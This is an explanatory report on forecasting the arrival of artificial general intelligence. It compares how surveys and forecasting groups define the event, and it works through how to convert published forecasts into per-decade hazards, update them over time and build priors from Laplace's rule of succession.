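# Forecasting when artificial general intelligence will arrive, and why probabilities per decade are hard to compare

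## What a forecast of AGI has to specify

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as people can. The word "general" distinguishes it from systems with a single skill, such as a chess program, but "virtually any" doesn't specify how many exceptions to allow. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that supercomputers would reach human level by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which describes the group's forecasting method. By late 2026, published dates for AGI ranged from 2027 to beyond 2100.

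A government drafting AI law needs some idea of when AGI will arrive, and so does a student choosing a career. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, partly to help such decision-makers, but warned that people who are good at AI research may have no particular skill at forecasting it. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, concludes that no experts can simply name the date, and that there are only several groups with different weaknesses. People still have to make plans. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary from November 2026, the blogger Zvi called a plan bad if it only works when the crucial events happen after 2027, or if it has no fallback in case they haven't happened by the end of that year.

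### Terms from probability

Take an invented forecaster who gives AGI a 20% chance by the end of 2030 and a 60% chance by the end of 2040. Those are cumulative probabilities: each is the chance that the event has happened by the given date, in whatever year. The hazard is the chance that the event happens in a period, given that it has not happened before. Between the two dates this forecaster adds 40 percentage points, but they come out of the 80 that were left at the end of 2030, so the hazard for the decade is 50%. Writing F(t) for the cumulative probability at date t, the hazard between dates a and b is

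$$h = \frac{F(b)-F(a)}{1-F(a)}$$

"Probability per decade" could mean either the 40 points or the 50%, which is the hazard. The hazard is more useful because it is the chance a person would face at the start of 2031 if AGI had not yet arrived. From here on, "probability per decade" means the hazard over ten years.

The median date is when the cumulative probability reaches 50%, which for this forecaster is somewhere in the 2030s. It may not be the most likely year, and someone who gives AGI a 40% chance of ever arriving has no median date. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so about one in five of the events they give a 20% chance occur. A single event is little evidence of calibration. If AGI arrives in 2029, the person who gave it a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 may still have been right to give 20%.

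This arithmetic helps only if the event is clearly defined. The forecast "AGI, 50% by 2035" doesn't specify what would count as AGI, what the forecaster assumes about the world in the meantime, when the forecaster made it, or how to tell whether it came true.

### The event

Grace and colleagues asked about two events. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) is the point at which, for every occupation, somebody could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers told respondents to set aside work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about feasibility rather than adoption. Both events include manual work; the lead-up to the FAOL question covered surgeons and truck drivers,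 among others. Because the definitions cover every task or occupation, a single one that machines cannot do better than people, or can do only at a higher cost, is enough to delay the event.

Small changes in wording can change which machines count as HLMI. 80,000 Hours paraphrases HLMI as doing every task better *or* more cheaply than humans, while Grace and colleagues require both. A machine that translated contracts badly for a hundredth of the usual fee would meet only the paraphrased standard on that task.

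The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a recurring survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and successful forecasters. For the April and May 2026 round, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In a note, the institute also gives a shorter definition, which requires the system to beat "top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks. That is a noticeably higher bar than the 90th percentile, so a reader who sees only the shorter definition will picture a different event.

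The AI Futures Project has mostly stopped using the word AGI, except as a loose label for several milestones that it defines separately. An Automated Coder can replace all the coding staff of a company that is trying to build AGI. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) also describe this as the point at which the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as the top human experts at nearly every kind of cognitive work. For modelling, the group uses a thought experiment in which the system is placed in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. To qualify, it must then be able to fully automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States.

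| Event | Level of skill | Physical work | Limit on cost | Sale or use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Better than human workers at every task | Included | Cheaper than human workers | Not needed |
| FAOL | Better than human workers in every occupation | Included | Cheaper than human workers | Not needed |
| LEAP's AGI | Above the 90th-percentile professional on 90% of tasks in each occupation | Excluded | Five times human cost | Must be on the market |
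| Automated Coder | Equal to a whole coding staff | Excluded | 5% of the company's computing power | Not needed |
| TED-AI | Equal to top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Excluded | Any tenth of the jobs on half of US computing power for AI | Not needed |

The Automated Coder is the easiest to meet, since it concerns one kind of work at a few firms. HLMI and FAOL are the hardest, because they add physical work, allow only exceptions like jury duty, and require machines to cost less than human workers. There should be little distance between HLMI and FAOL, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task ought to be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Grace and colleagues point this out and call it surprising that their respondents put FAOL more than sixty years after HLMI.

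A system could meet the definition of either LEAP's AGI or TED-AI without meeting the other. TED-AI requires more skill, and it means that 95% of remote jobs could be done without people. A system could satisfy LEAP's criteria while failing at a tenth of the tasks in every job, so every job might still need a human. But a TED-AI would not count as AGI under LEAP's definition while its developer kept it in-house, or if it were sold at ten times the cost of a human expert.

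A definition can be both too strict and too lax, as 80,000 Hours says of the four-part definition on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. The definition requires general robotic abilities, and robotics lags behind, so it might exclude an AI that could do most remote jobs. It also doesn't test for long projects or original scientific insight, so an AI might meet it and still be unable to do most of those jobs.

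### The conditions

Before the HLMI question, Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption." A world war would presumably break that assumption, but it is less clear from the wording whether a law against large training runs would. The FAOL question came without this instruction, so the two questions rest on different assumptions even though they were part of the same survey.

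The AI Futures Project makes a further assumption in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), that there will be no substantial deliberate slowdown. Since the summer of 2026, the group has forecast what happens if progress is as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier materials implied that its forecasts allowed for some political and other non-technical delays, but some of its forecasters were assuming no such delays. This suggests that even the people who make a forecast can easily overlook its conditions.

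LEAP's question about whether AGI will come before 2100 has no such condition, so panelists who expect a war, a recession or a treaty should already have lowered their probabilities to account for it. The dates they give are conditional, however, because the institute asked for the year assuming that AGI does come before 2100.

To turn a conditional forecast into an unconditional one, a reader has to estimate how likely the condition is to hold and how likely the event is if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance by 2035 provided nobody seriously slows development down. A reader who thinks such a slowdown is 25% likely, and that it would reduce the chance of AGI by 2035 to 20%, should arrive at 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%, or 50%. Another reader who accepts the same forecast and the same 20% estimate, but is nearly certain of a slowdown, should arrive at a figure close to 20%.

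At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that AI development has to slow down enough for people to steer it safely, though he called an outright stop infeasible and undesirable. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he disclosed that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of a model's training. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press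 report published by WPXI.

Anthropic postponed one training run by six weeks but did not stop its research, so a forecast of AGI that assumes no substantial slowdown does not need to change. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, and thought the true figure was slightly higher. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in the context of a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

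Other measures would do more. Amodei proposed that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and committed Anthropic to trying a 14-day version. Lifland projects that the longer wait, in force from January 2027, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and TED-AI by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, a further milestone at which AI is far beyond the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. It estimates a delay of 126 days for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day wait. The effect stays modest because research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

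All these figures depend on one group's modelling and deserve about as much weight as that modelling. They still show roughly where the condition starts to matter. Waiting periods move a date by months. Lifland would like to see a pause in AI research, followed by an international agreement to slow down for many years, and those measures would make the group's own conditional forecasts useless as predictions of what will happen.

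### The date of the forecast

The AI Futures Project publishes its revisions, which makes it a good example of how a forecast changes. In December 2025 its rebuilt model put full automation of coding roughly three to five years later than the model behind the group's April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*. Most of that shift came from correcting how the model handled AI's contribution to AI research, and less from new evidence. But Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that by April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid 2028, in three months.

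The largest jump came in November. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, had sent four researchers to Anthropic for eleven weeks. On 5 November it reported that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI was helping to develop it. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher, a system that can take over all AI research from people, would exist before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues all expected one in 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

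These new dates may not last either. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report as proprietary, so outsiders cannot judge how strong it is. Zvi puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thinks much of the shift came from people catching up on things they could have known months earlier. Metaculus' median forecast for AGI has moved in both directions. In 2020 it was about fifty years away, and in February 2026 it was 2033, two years later than it had been a year before.

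A line such as "experts expect AGI around 2031" is therefore nearly worthless without the month in which the experts said it. The definition of AGI may also include a date. LEAP compares the machine with professionals as they performed in 2025, and TED-AI has to demonstrate its abilities in the present-day economy. HLMI's definition doesn't specify a year for the human workers. If workers in 2040 do their jobs with excellent AI tools, a machine has to outperform people who are much more capable than workers were in 2023, and the standard keeps rising as the tools improve.

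### How anyone would know

If somebody announced in 2031 that HLMI had arrived, the claim would be hard to prove or refute, because the definition concerns what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them that way. The definitions of the Automated Coder and TED-AI also rest on hypotheticals. The first depends on how a company would choose between its engineers and its AI, which no company may ever have to do, and the second depends on a journey back in time.

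LEAP at least has a procedure for deciding whether AGI exists: more than half of its panelists must agree that it does. Respondents are therefore forecasting a vote, and they have to allow for the chance that the panel agrees two years late, or too early in a burst of excitement. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticises an earlier LEAP question, which asked what percentage of panelists would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI at the end of 2030. The institute then presented those percentages as the probabilities of the three scenarios, which are different quantities. A respondent who feels sure that 70% of the panel will choose "moderate" answers 70%, despite being practically certain that "moderate" will win. The 2026 AGI question avoids that mistake by asking for the probability of a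 majority.

A forecast can instead define AGI by a test that a machine either passes or fails, but results on tests can differ greatly from results at work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued in November 2026 that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmark charts imply, and that the gap is growing. Benchmarks favour tasks with a clear right answer because a computer can grade them. Naam had little data from Anthropic, the company at the centre of METR's report, which is a major gap in the comparison. Still, if he is even partly right, a definition tied to a benchmark could be met years before one tied to employment.

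### A threshold on a rising curve

On most of these definitions, AGI is a threshold that rising capability eventually crosses, so its date depends on where the definition sets the threshold. If two definitions differ by an amount *d* of capability, and capability grows by *r* a year, their dates differ by about *d*/*r* years. The dates are therefore close together if growth is fast and spread over decades if it is slow. Lifland and colleagues, who expect AI to speed up its own development, have a Superhuman AI Researcher and quite possibly a TED-AI arriving within about a year of each other. The choice of definition hardly changes what to do on their forecast, but it can move the date by a generation for somebody who expects steady, slower progress.

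The same goes for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to make better AI models, which many forecasters treat as the turning point. Amodei describes it as a broad spectrum, from AI that speeds up calculations on a company's chips, which Anthropic has had for years, to AI that builds its successor with no human involved. Zvi agrees that it will not start at a precise moment, but still finds it useful to speak of a point after which it has clearly begun.

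This is also why people can look at the same systems in late 2026 and disagree about whether AGI is already here. AI's abilities are uneven, so Amodei and Naam could both be right when Amodei writes that it is surpassing humans in domain after domain and Naam writes that it is far weaker at messy real work than the charts suggest. People who judge AI by the hardest problems it has solved will be inclined to say AGI is here, while those who ask whether it could hold an ordinary office job for a year, unsupervised, will probably say it isn't. The phrase "as well as people can" doesn't specify which people, for how long, or with how much help. In November 2026, even Lifland and colleagues, whose published forecasts are among the earliest, still placed TED-AI in the future, so anyone who says AGI has arrived must be using a lower bar than TED-AI.

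## Converting published forecasts into a probability per decade

Some forecasters name the year by which they see a 50% chance of AGI, others give a probability that it arrives by a fixed date, and a few give dates that apply only if AGI arrives at all. Simple arithmetic can convert any of these into a ten-year hazard, which is the probability that AGI arrives within a decade if it has not arrived before that decade begins. Most conversions require an assumption about the years between the published points. The per-decade figures below are calculated here from published numbers, and the forecasters did not state them.

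### Survival, mass and hazard

The mathematics for this conversion comes from insurance. According to *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, nineteenth-century maritime and life insurers used it to calculate profitable rates, and engineers now apply it to machine parts. It works for any event that happens at most once, at an unknown date.

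Survival is the chance that the event has not happened by date t, or 1 − F(t). Probability mass is the chance, as seen from today, that the event falls between dates a and b, or F(b) − F(a). The hazard for that period is the probability mass divided by survival at date a.

Suppose a forecaster assigns 20 percentage points of probability to AGI arriving in each of the next three decades. Survival, the probability that AGI has not yet arrived, is 100%, 80% and 60% at the start of those decades, so the hazards are 20%, 25% and 33%. A fourth decade with 20 points would have a hazard of 50%. A forecaster who spreads probability evenly across decades is therefore predicting that the hazard will rise each decade until AGI arrives.

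Multiplying the chances of getting through each decade without AGI gives the probability that it has not arrived by the end of the period. Here that is 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.67, or 40%, so the cumulative probability that AGI has arrived is 60%. Adding up the hazards would wrongly give 78%.

### One date and a constant hazard

A forecaster who publishes only a median leaves the rest of the curve open. The simplest way to fill it in is to assume that the hazard never changes. Survival then halves every T years, where T is the number of years to the median, and the hazard over ten years is

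$$h_{10} = 1 - 0.5^{10/T}$$

For a probability p within T years, replace 0.5 with 1 − p.

| Years to the median | Hazard per decade |
|---|---|
| 5 | 75% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 20 | 29% |
| 30 | 21% |
| 50 | 13% |
| 100 | 7% |

Moving a forecast's median from 10 years away to 5 adds 25 percentage points to the probability per decade, while moving it from 100 years away to 50 adds only 6.

Textbooks write the same curve as F(t) = 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is a rate per year and the median is ln 2/λ. NIST's handbook page *Exponential* notes that this is the only distribution with a constant hazard. The rate λ is not a probability, and multiplying it by ten overstates the chance per decade. NASA illustrates the conversion with a "100-year flood", which has a rate of one in a hundred per year. The chance of at least one such flood in ten years is 9.5%, slightly less than the 10% most people would guess.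 The gap is much wider for likelier events. A 5% chance every year amounts to 40% per decade, and a 10% chance amounts to 65%.

### First example: the 2023 survey of researchers

In October 2023, the AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, which was 24 years away, and FAOL a 50% chance by 2116, which was 93 years away. Under a constant hazard, these become

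$$1 - 0.5^{10/24} \approx 25\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - 0.5^{10/93} \approx 7\%$$

per decade.

The survey also gives dates for a 10% chance, which provide a partial check on the assumption of a constant hazard. A constant hazard reaches 10% after about 15% of the time it takes to reach 50%, which is 3.6 years for HLMI and 14 years for FAOL. That puts the 10% dates around the middle of 2027 and the end of 2037, compared with the published dates of 2027 and 2037.

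This close match doesn't mean that the respondents believe in a constant hazard. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for waiting times, to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. Many of the individual curves may have had rising hazards. But averaging people who expect HLMI soon with people who expect it late pushes the hazard down over time, because once the early dates have passed, most of the remaining probability comes from those who expect it late. The two effects could roughly cancel out. So 25% per decade is a fair summary of the published average curve, but it may poorly describe what any one researcher thinks.

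The conversion also changes how the shift since the previous survey looks. Between 2022 and 2023, the hazard rose by roughly half for both HLMI (from about 17% to 25% per decade) and FAOL (from about 5% to 7%). The change in FAOL looks much larger in medians, which moved 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for FAOL, because even a small change in the hazard moves a median by decades when it is more than a century away.

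### Second example: LEAP in spring 2026

Converting the LEAP survey's dates takes an extra step because they assume that AGI arrives before 2100. In the Forecasting Research Institute's April and May 2026 round, the median expert gave that an 80% chance. On that assumption, the experts forecast a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

Multiplying each of those three percentages by 0.8 removes the condition and gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The hazard for each period is the probability that AGI arrives during it, given that it has not arrived earlier. Between the end of 2039 and the end of 2050, for example, the cumulative probability rises by 20 of the remaining 80 percentage points, so the hazard is 25% over eleven years. This is equivalent to 1 − 0.75^(10/11), or 23%, per decade.

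| Period | Survival at the start | Cumulative probability at the end | Hazard per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 to 2039 | 100% | 20% | 15% |
| 2040 to 2050 | 80% | 40% | 23% |
| 2051 to 2065 | 60% | 60% | 24% |
| 2066 to 2099 | 40% | 80% | 18% |

The table assumes a hazard that is constant within each period but can differ between periods. For any changing rate, NIST likewise recommends dividing the curve into short stretches and using the average rate in each.

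"Median 2050" is misleading without the condition. On these figures, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 40%, and it reaches 50% around 2057. A hurried reader could easily take 2050 for the 50% date, because the institute's heading puts the expectation of AGI before 2100 next to "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". Treating 2050 as a plain median gives about 25% per decade up to that year, when the correct average is about 19%. The error grows as the chance of AGI ever arriving falls. A sceptic who gives AGI a 10% chance this century can also have a conditional median of 2050, which implies a 5% chance by then.

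Multiplying the medians is only an approximation, because the 80% and the dates summarise answers to two different questions, and the person in the middle on one may not be in the middle on the other. Take three invented panelists:

- Ana gives AGI a 30% chance before 2100, but thinks that if current methods work at all they will work soon, so she puts 90% of that chance before 2050. Her probability by 2050 is 27%.
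- Ben says 80% and 20%, which makes 16%.
- Chloe says 90% and 50%, which makes 45%.

The median answers are 80% and 50%, and their product is 40%, but the median of the three people's actual probabilities is 27%. Multiplying the medians would be exact if everyone who was more confident about AGI also expected it earlier, so the size of the error depends on how the two answers are correlated across panelists. The correct method multiplies each panelist's own answers and then takes the median, which requires the individual responses. Without them, it is safer to read the hazards in the table as "somewhere around 15%" and "somewhere over 20%".

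Even on the same scale, 25% for HLMI and 15% for LEAP's AGI are probabilities of different events. The forecasts also come from different years, so the next step is to correct for that.

### Bringing an old forecast up to date

An old forecast usually includes some probability for years that have since passed. If the event hasn't happened by date c, that probability has to go, and what remains has to be scaled up so that it adds to 100% again (counting the chance that the event never happens):

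$$F_{\text{new}}(t) = \frac{F(t) - F(c)}{1 - F(c)}$$

In a 2023 review, the research group Epoch AI put ten forecasts of AGI or transformative AI into a common format, listing the probability of arrival by 2030, 2050 and 2100 and the dates by which the probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. It recorded the Metaculus forecast of October 2022 as 10% by 2025, 29% by 2030, 50% by 2039 and 63% by 2050. The event had not happened by the end of 2025, so updating the forecast means subtracting 10 percentage points from each later probability and dividing the result by 0.9. The chance by 2030 then falls from 29% to 21%, the chance by 2050 from 63% to 59%, and the median moves from 2039 to about 2043.

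Under a constant hazard, the median always stays the same distance away. A person who learned nothing after the 2023 survey except that HLMI had not arrived by the end of 2026 would still put the median 24 years away, which moves it from 2047 to about 2050. Quoting the survey's 2047 unchanged in late 2026 therefore implies a higher hazard than the survey's. Other curves respond differently. For example, a forecaster who was sure that AGI would come in the 2040s has no reason to change the forecast because the 2020s passed without it.

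F(c) is hard to find because few forecasters publish it for the year a reader needs. Epoch AI filled such gaps by fitting gamma curves to the known points, and warned that the results would miss some of what the forecasters believed. The entry for Holden Karnofsky shows how large the error might be. Karnofsky had written that there was more than a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Epoch AI fitted its curve to the 2060 and 2100 figures and ignored the one for 2036, and the curve gives a 24% chance by 2030. "More than 10%" by 2036 does not strictly rule that out, but it is hard to believe that someone who expected 24% by 2030 would have put it that way. Updating this entry for the years that have passed since would mean removing probability that Karnofsky may never have assigned to those years.

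Non-arrival is also only one piece of evidence, and often a weak one. The mechanical update puts the Metaculus median at about 2043, but by February 2026 the site's actual median was 2033. Its users had seen three more years of AI progress, which evidently mattered far more to them than AGI's non-arrival. New evidence can also move a forecast later. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the probability that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028, because unusually fast progress had seemed quite plausible for 2025 and had not come. The formula above accounts only for the fact that AGI hasn't arrived, so it is usually just the first step in updating an old forecast.

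### Why the hazard might change

People learn about a problem's difficulty by failing to solve it. Suppose someone gives even odds to two views: AGI is fairly easy, with a hazard of 50% per decade, or it is hard, with a hazard of 5%. Their overall hazard for the first decade is about 28%. If that decade passes without AGI, the hazard for the next is 21%, and after another failure it is 15%. The hazard falls, even though each view holds it constant, because every failure makes the easy view less likely. Tom Davidson built this kind of learning into a framework for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He gave weights to many possible distributions, then adjusted the weights for the failure to build AGI by the end of 2020. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for the chance of success after a run of failures, also gives a falling hazard.

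Davidson's framework also measures effort in researcher time or computing power ("compute"), as well as years, and assigns probabilities to how much of these inputs AGI will take. The hazard therefore depends on how fast the inputs grow. A year in which the world's AI compute triples covers much more of the range of possible requirements than a year in which it grows by a tenth, so it carries a higher chance of success.

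#### The argument that the chance will peak and then fall

80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which Benjamin Todd updated in October 2026, applies this reasoning to the next few years. The compute available for training and running AI is growing about threefold a year and the research workforce is also growing fast, but neither can keep up this pace for long. AI chips already take up around half of the most advanced production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading ones, so after one more doubling their number can grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories. Those factories need lithography machines from a single supplier, ASML, which might be able to support only 20% annual growth in chip production from 2029. With chips getting 30% more efficient each year, compute would then grow by about 50% a year. Electricity is also a limit, because AI chips may need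 4% of the US supply by 2028, and ten times as many would need 40%.

If the compute that AGI requires is equally likely to lie anywhere on a logarithmic scale, growth of 50% a year covers just over a third as much of that scale as tripling does, and the chance of AGI per year should fall to about the same fraction. 80,000 Hours estimates a slightly milder slowdown, in which two years' worth of progress would take three to five years, or five to seven if the workforce also stops growing quickly. It expects the turning point between 2028 and 2032. If AI that can contribute to AI research hasn't arrived by then, the annual probability drops substantially.

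Todd very roughly puts 40% on transformative AI within the next few years, 30% on a slower path that gets there before 2036, and 30% on everything else, assuming no major pause. He adds that these numbers can easily move by 25 points from one day to the next. If the first scenario covers the years to the end of 2029, his forecast implies a hazard of about 14% a year until then and 11% a year from 2030 to 2035, with a median in 2031. He doesn't say how the last 30% is spread. If half of it falls in the thirty years after 2035, the hazard over those years would be 21% per *decade*, and the median would jump from 2031 to 2065 if 2036 began without AGI. A person who holds this view can consistently go from expecting AGI in five years to expecting it in thirty just because it hasn't arrived.

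*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives some quantitative support for the link between compute and progress. It models the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take human experts. In the model, a longer horizon comes from more training compute and better algorithms, and better algorithms come from experiments, which also use compute. Because compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the horizon. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, the paper forecasts that AI will first complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the past trend continued.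 For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

As a test, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found roughly the relationship they expected. They don't regard that as decisive, and the largest models showed signs of levelling off. The premise of steady growth has also weakened, because the time horizon doubled every seven months before 2024 and has doubled every four months since, according to 80,000 Hours.

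#### The reply from AI-assisted research

All of this assumes that the supply of people and chips will continue to limit progress. If AI does more and more of the research, the effective workforce can keep growing after the supply of human researchers runs short. *Full Takeoff*-style models, as the AI Futures Project describes them, keep the older method of estimating how much compute AGI needs but add the automation of AI research, which brings the date forward. Davidson published such a model in 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports its main result that, under a wide range of assumptions, it might take only a few years to get from AI that slightly speeds up research to AI that can replace the researchers, because even partial automation speeds up what follows. The hazard could then stay high, or rise, while compute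 growth slows. AI revenue might also loosen the limits, since the trillions that AI might earn far exceed the $150 billion that TSMC has invested over the last five years.

Whitfill and colleagues exclude this possibility by assumption, as they make clear: in their main model, compute is the only input to better algorithms, so extra researchers, human or artificial, would make no difference. An appendix relaxes that. The growth rate of algorithms becomes

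$$g_{\text{algorithms}} = k\left[(1-\alpha)\,g_{\text{compute}} + \alpha\,g_{\text{labour}}\right]$$

where α is the weight of research labour relative to compute and k is a constant. If labour slows down along with compute, the original result stands. If AI multiplies the labour, the loss from slower compute growth is smaller, and how much smaller depends on α. The two sides disagree mainly about that weight. Somebody who thinks researchers have far more good ideas than they have chips to test them on should set α low and expect the hazard to fall in the 2030s. Somebody who thinks better ideas could make up for missing chips should set it high. METR's finding in November 2026 that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress is evidence that the feedback exists, but it comes from a period when compute was still growing fast, so it reveals little about what would happen if compute growth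 slowed.

The LEAP experts' hazards are lowest before 2040, where Todd puts most of the probability, and highest between 2040 and 2065. Part of the difference may come from LEAP's definition of AGI, which requires that it be on sale and that a majority of the panel recognise it. The experts also answered in the spring of 2026, before that autumn's run of AI proofs in mathematics. But a reader who accepts the argument about compute should not take LEAP's 15% as the chance for the coming decade and then assume that the chance will rise.

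## A starting estimate from the years without success

Researchers have been trying to build AGI since 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. If no one builds it in the last weeks of 2026, that will make seventy years without success. This record alone is enough for a rough forecast. Statisticians call such a forecast a prior, a starting probability that other evidence then raises or lowers.

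In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) considers someone who has been cut off from the world since 1956 except for one letter a year. Each letter reports how many people work on AI, how much computing power they use, and that AGI doesn't exist yet. Davidson asks what probability of AGI that person should hold. To count as AGI in his forecast, software must also cost no more than a human doing the same work.

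### Laplace's rule of succession

The basic method comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident people should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. When the method is applied to AGI, each year of research is treated as a trial that succeeds with probability *p*. Nobody knows *p*, but the method assumes that it is the same every year and that every value between 0 and 1 was equally likely at the start.

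For a given *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Averaging over all the possible values gives

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^n \, dp = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

To find the chance of *m* more failures after the first *n*, divide the chance of *n* + *m* failures by the chance of *n*:

$$P(\text{no success in the next } m \text{ years}) = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

After *n* years without success, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(*n* + 2). An easy way to remember this is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then take the fraction of years that were successes.

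At the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, one for each year without AGI, so the chance of AGI in 2021 was 1/66, and the chance by the end of 2036 was 1 − 65/81, or 20%. By the end of 2026 there will have been 70 failures, and the same formula gives a chance of 1 − 71/81, or about 12%, by the end of 2036 (calculated here). Most of the drop comes from having six fewer years left. The extra failures only lower the annual chance from 1/66 to 1/72.

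### What is wrong with the rule

Laplace's rule gives the first year of effort a 50% chance of success and the first ten years 91%. People already knew in 1956 that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. In a later piece, *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, Davidson concludes that the rule typically overestimates the chance of unprecedented events because it ignores this kind of knowledge. The high starting estimate also makes today's estimate too high, because the rule lowers it only in response to the failures so far. Davidson compares this to guessing that a month-old building will stand for about another month, despite knowing that most buildings last much longer.

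The rule's early predictions also depend on the unit of time. If a trial lasts two years, the chance of AGI in the first decade is 83%, and if it lasts a month, the chance is 99%. The choice of unit matters much less after seventy years. For the decade after 2026, the chance is 12.5% with one-month trials and 11% with ten-year trials (calculated here).

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, illustrate the problem with two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and gives the next decade a 67% chance of being quiet. The other counts ten yearly trials and gets 52%. Dividing time ever more finely brings the answer down to 50%, and this limit gives a rule that doesn't depend on the unit. After *T* years without success, the chance of another *t* years without success is

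$$\frac{1}{1+t/T}$$

For AGI, with *T* = 70 and *t* = 10, the chance of success is 12.5%. But this rule is as optimistic about the early years as Laplace's. After one year of failed effort, it gives a 50% chance of success in the second. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using it when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

They first tried a prior that treats all timescales alike, but it gives no usable answer for an event that has never happened, so they had to add an imaginary success. The choice of prior matters much less for events with a long record. Chile had fourteen earthquakes of magnitude 8 or above between 1906 and 2022, and the chance of another before 2030 is 56% under their rule and 60% under Laplace's. A forecast of AGI depends far more on the forecaster's starting assumptions because there are no successes on record.

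### Davidson's repair

Davidson keeps the structure of Laplace's rule but lets the forecaster choose four inputs:

- The first-trial probability, *f*, is the chance of success one would have given to the very first trial. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2.
- The number of virtual successes, *v*, controls how firmly the forecaster holds that first opinion. Laplace's rule uses 1.
- The start date determines which failures count.
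- The definition of a trial could be a calendar year or some amount of research or computing power.

After *n* failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

$$\frac{v}{v/f+n}$$

With *v* = 1, this simplifies to 1/(1/*f* + *n*), and the chance of no success in the next *m* trials is (1/*f* + *n* − 1)/(1/*f* + *n* + *m* − 1). Before any trials, the median wait is 1/*f* − 1 trials. The table counts calendar years from 1956 and uses one virtual success. The annual chances and the last column are this report's own calculations.

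| First-trial probability | AGI within the first 100 years | Annual chance after 70 failures | AGI by 2036, seen from 2020 | AGI in the decade after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 99% | 1/72 | 20% | 12% |
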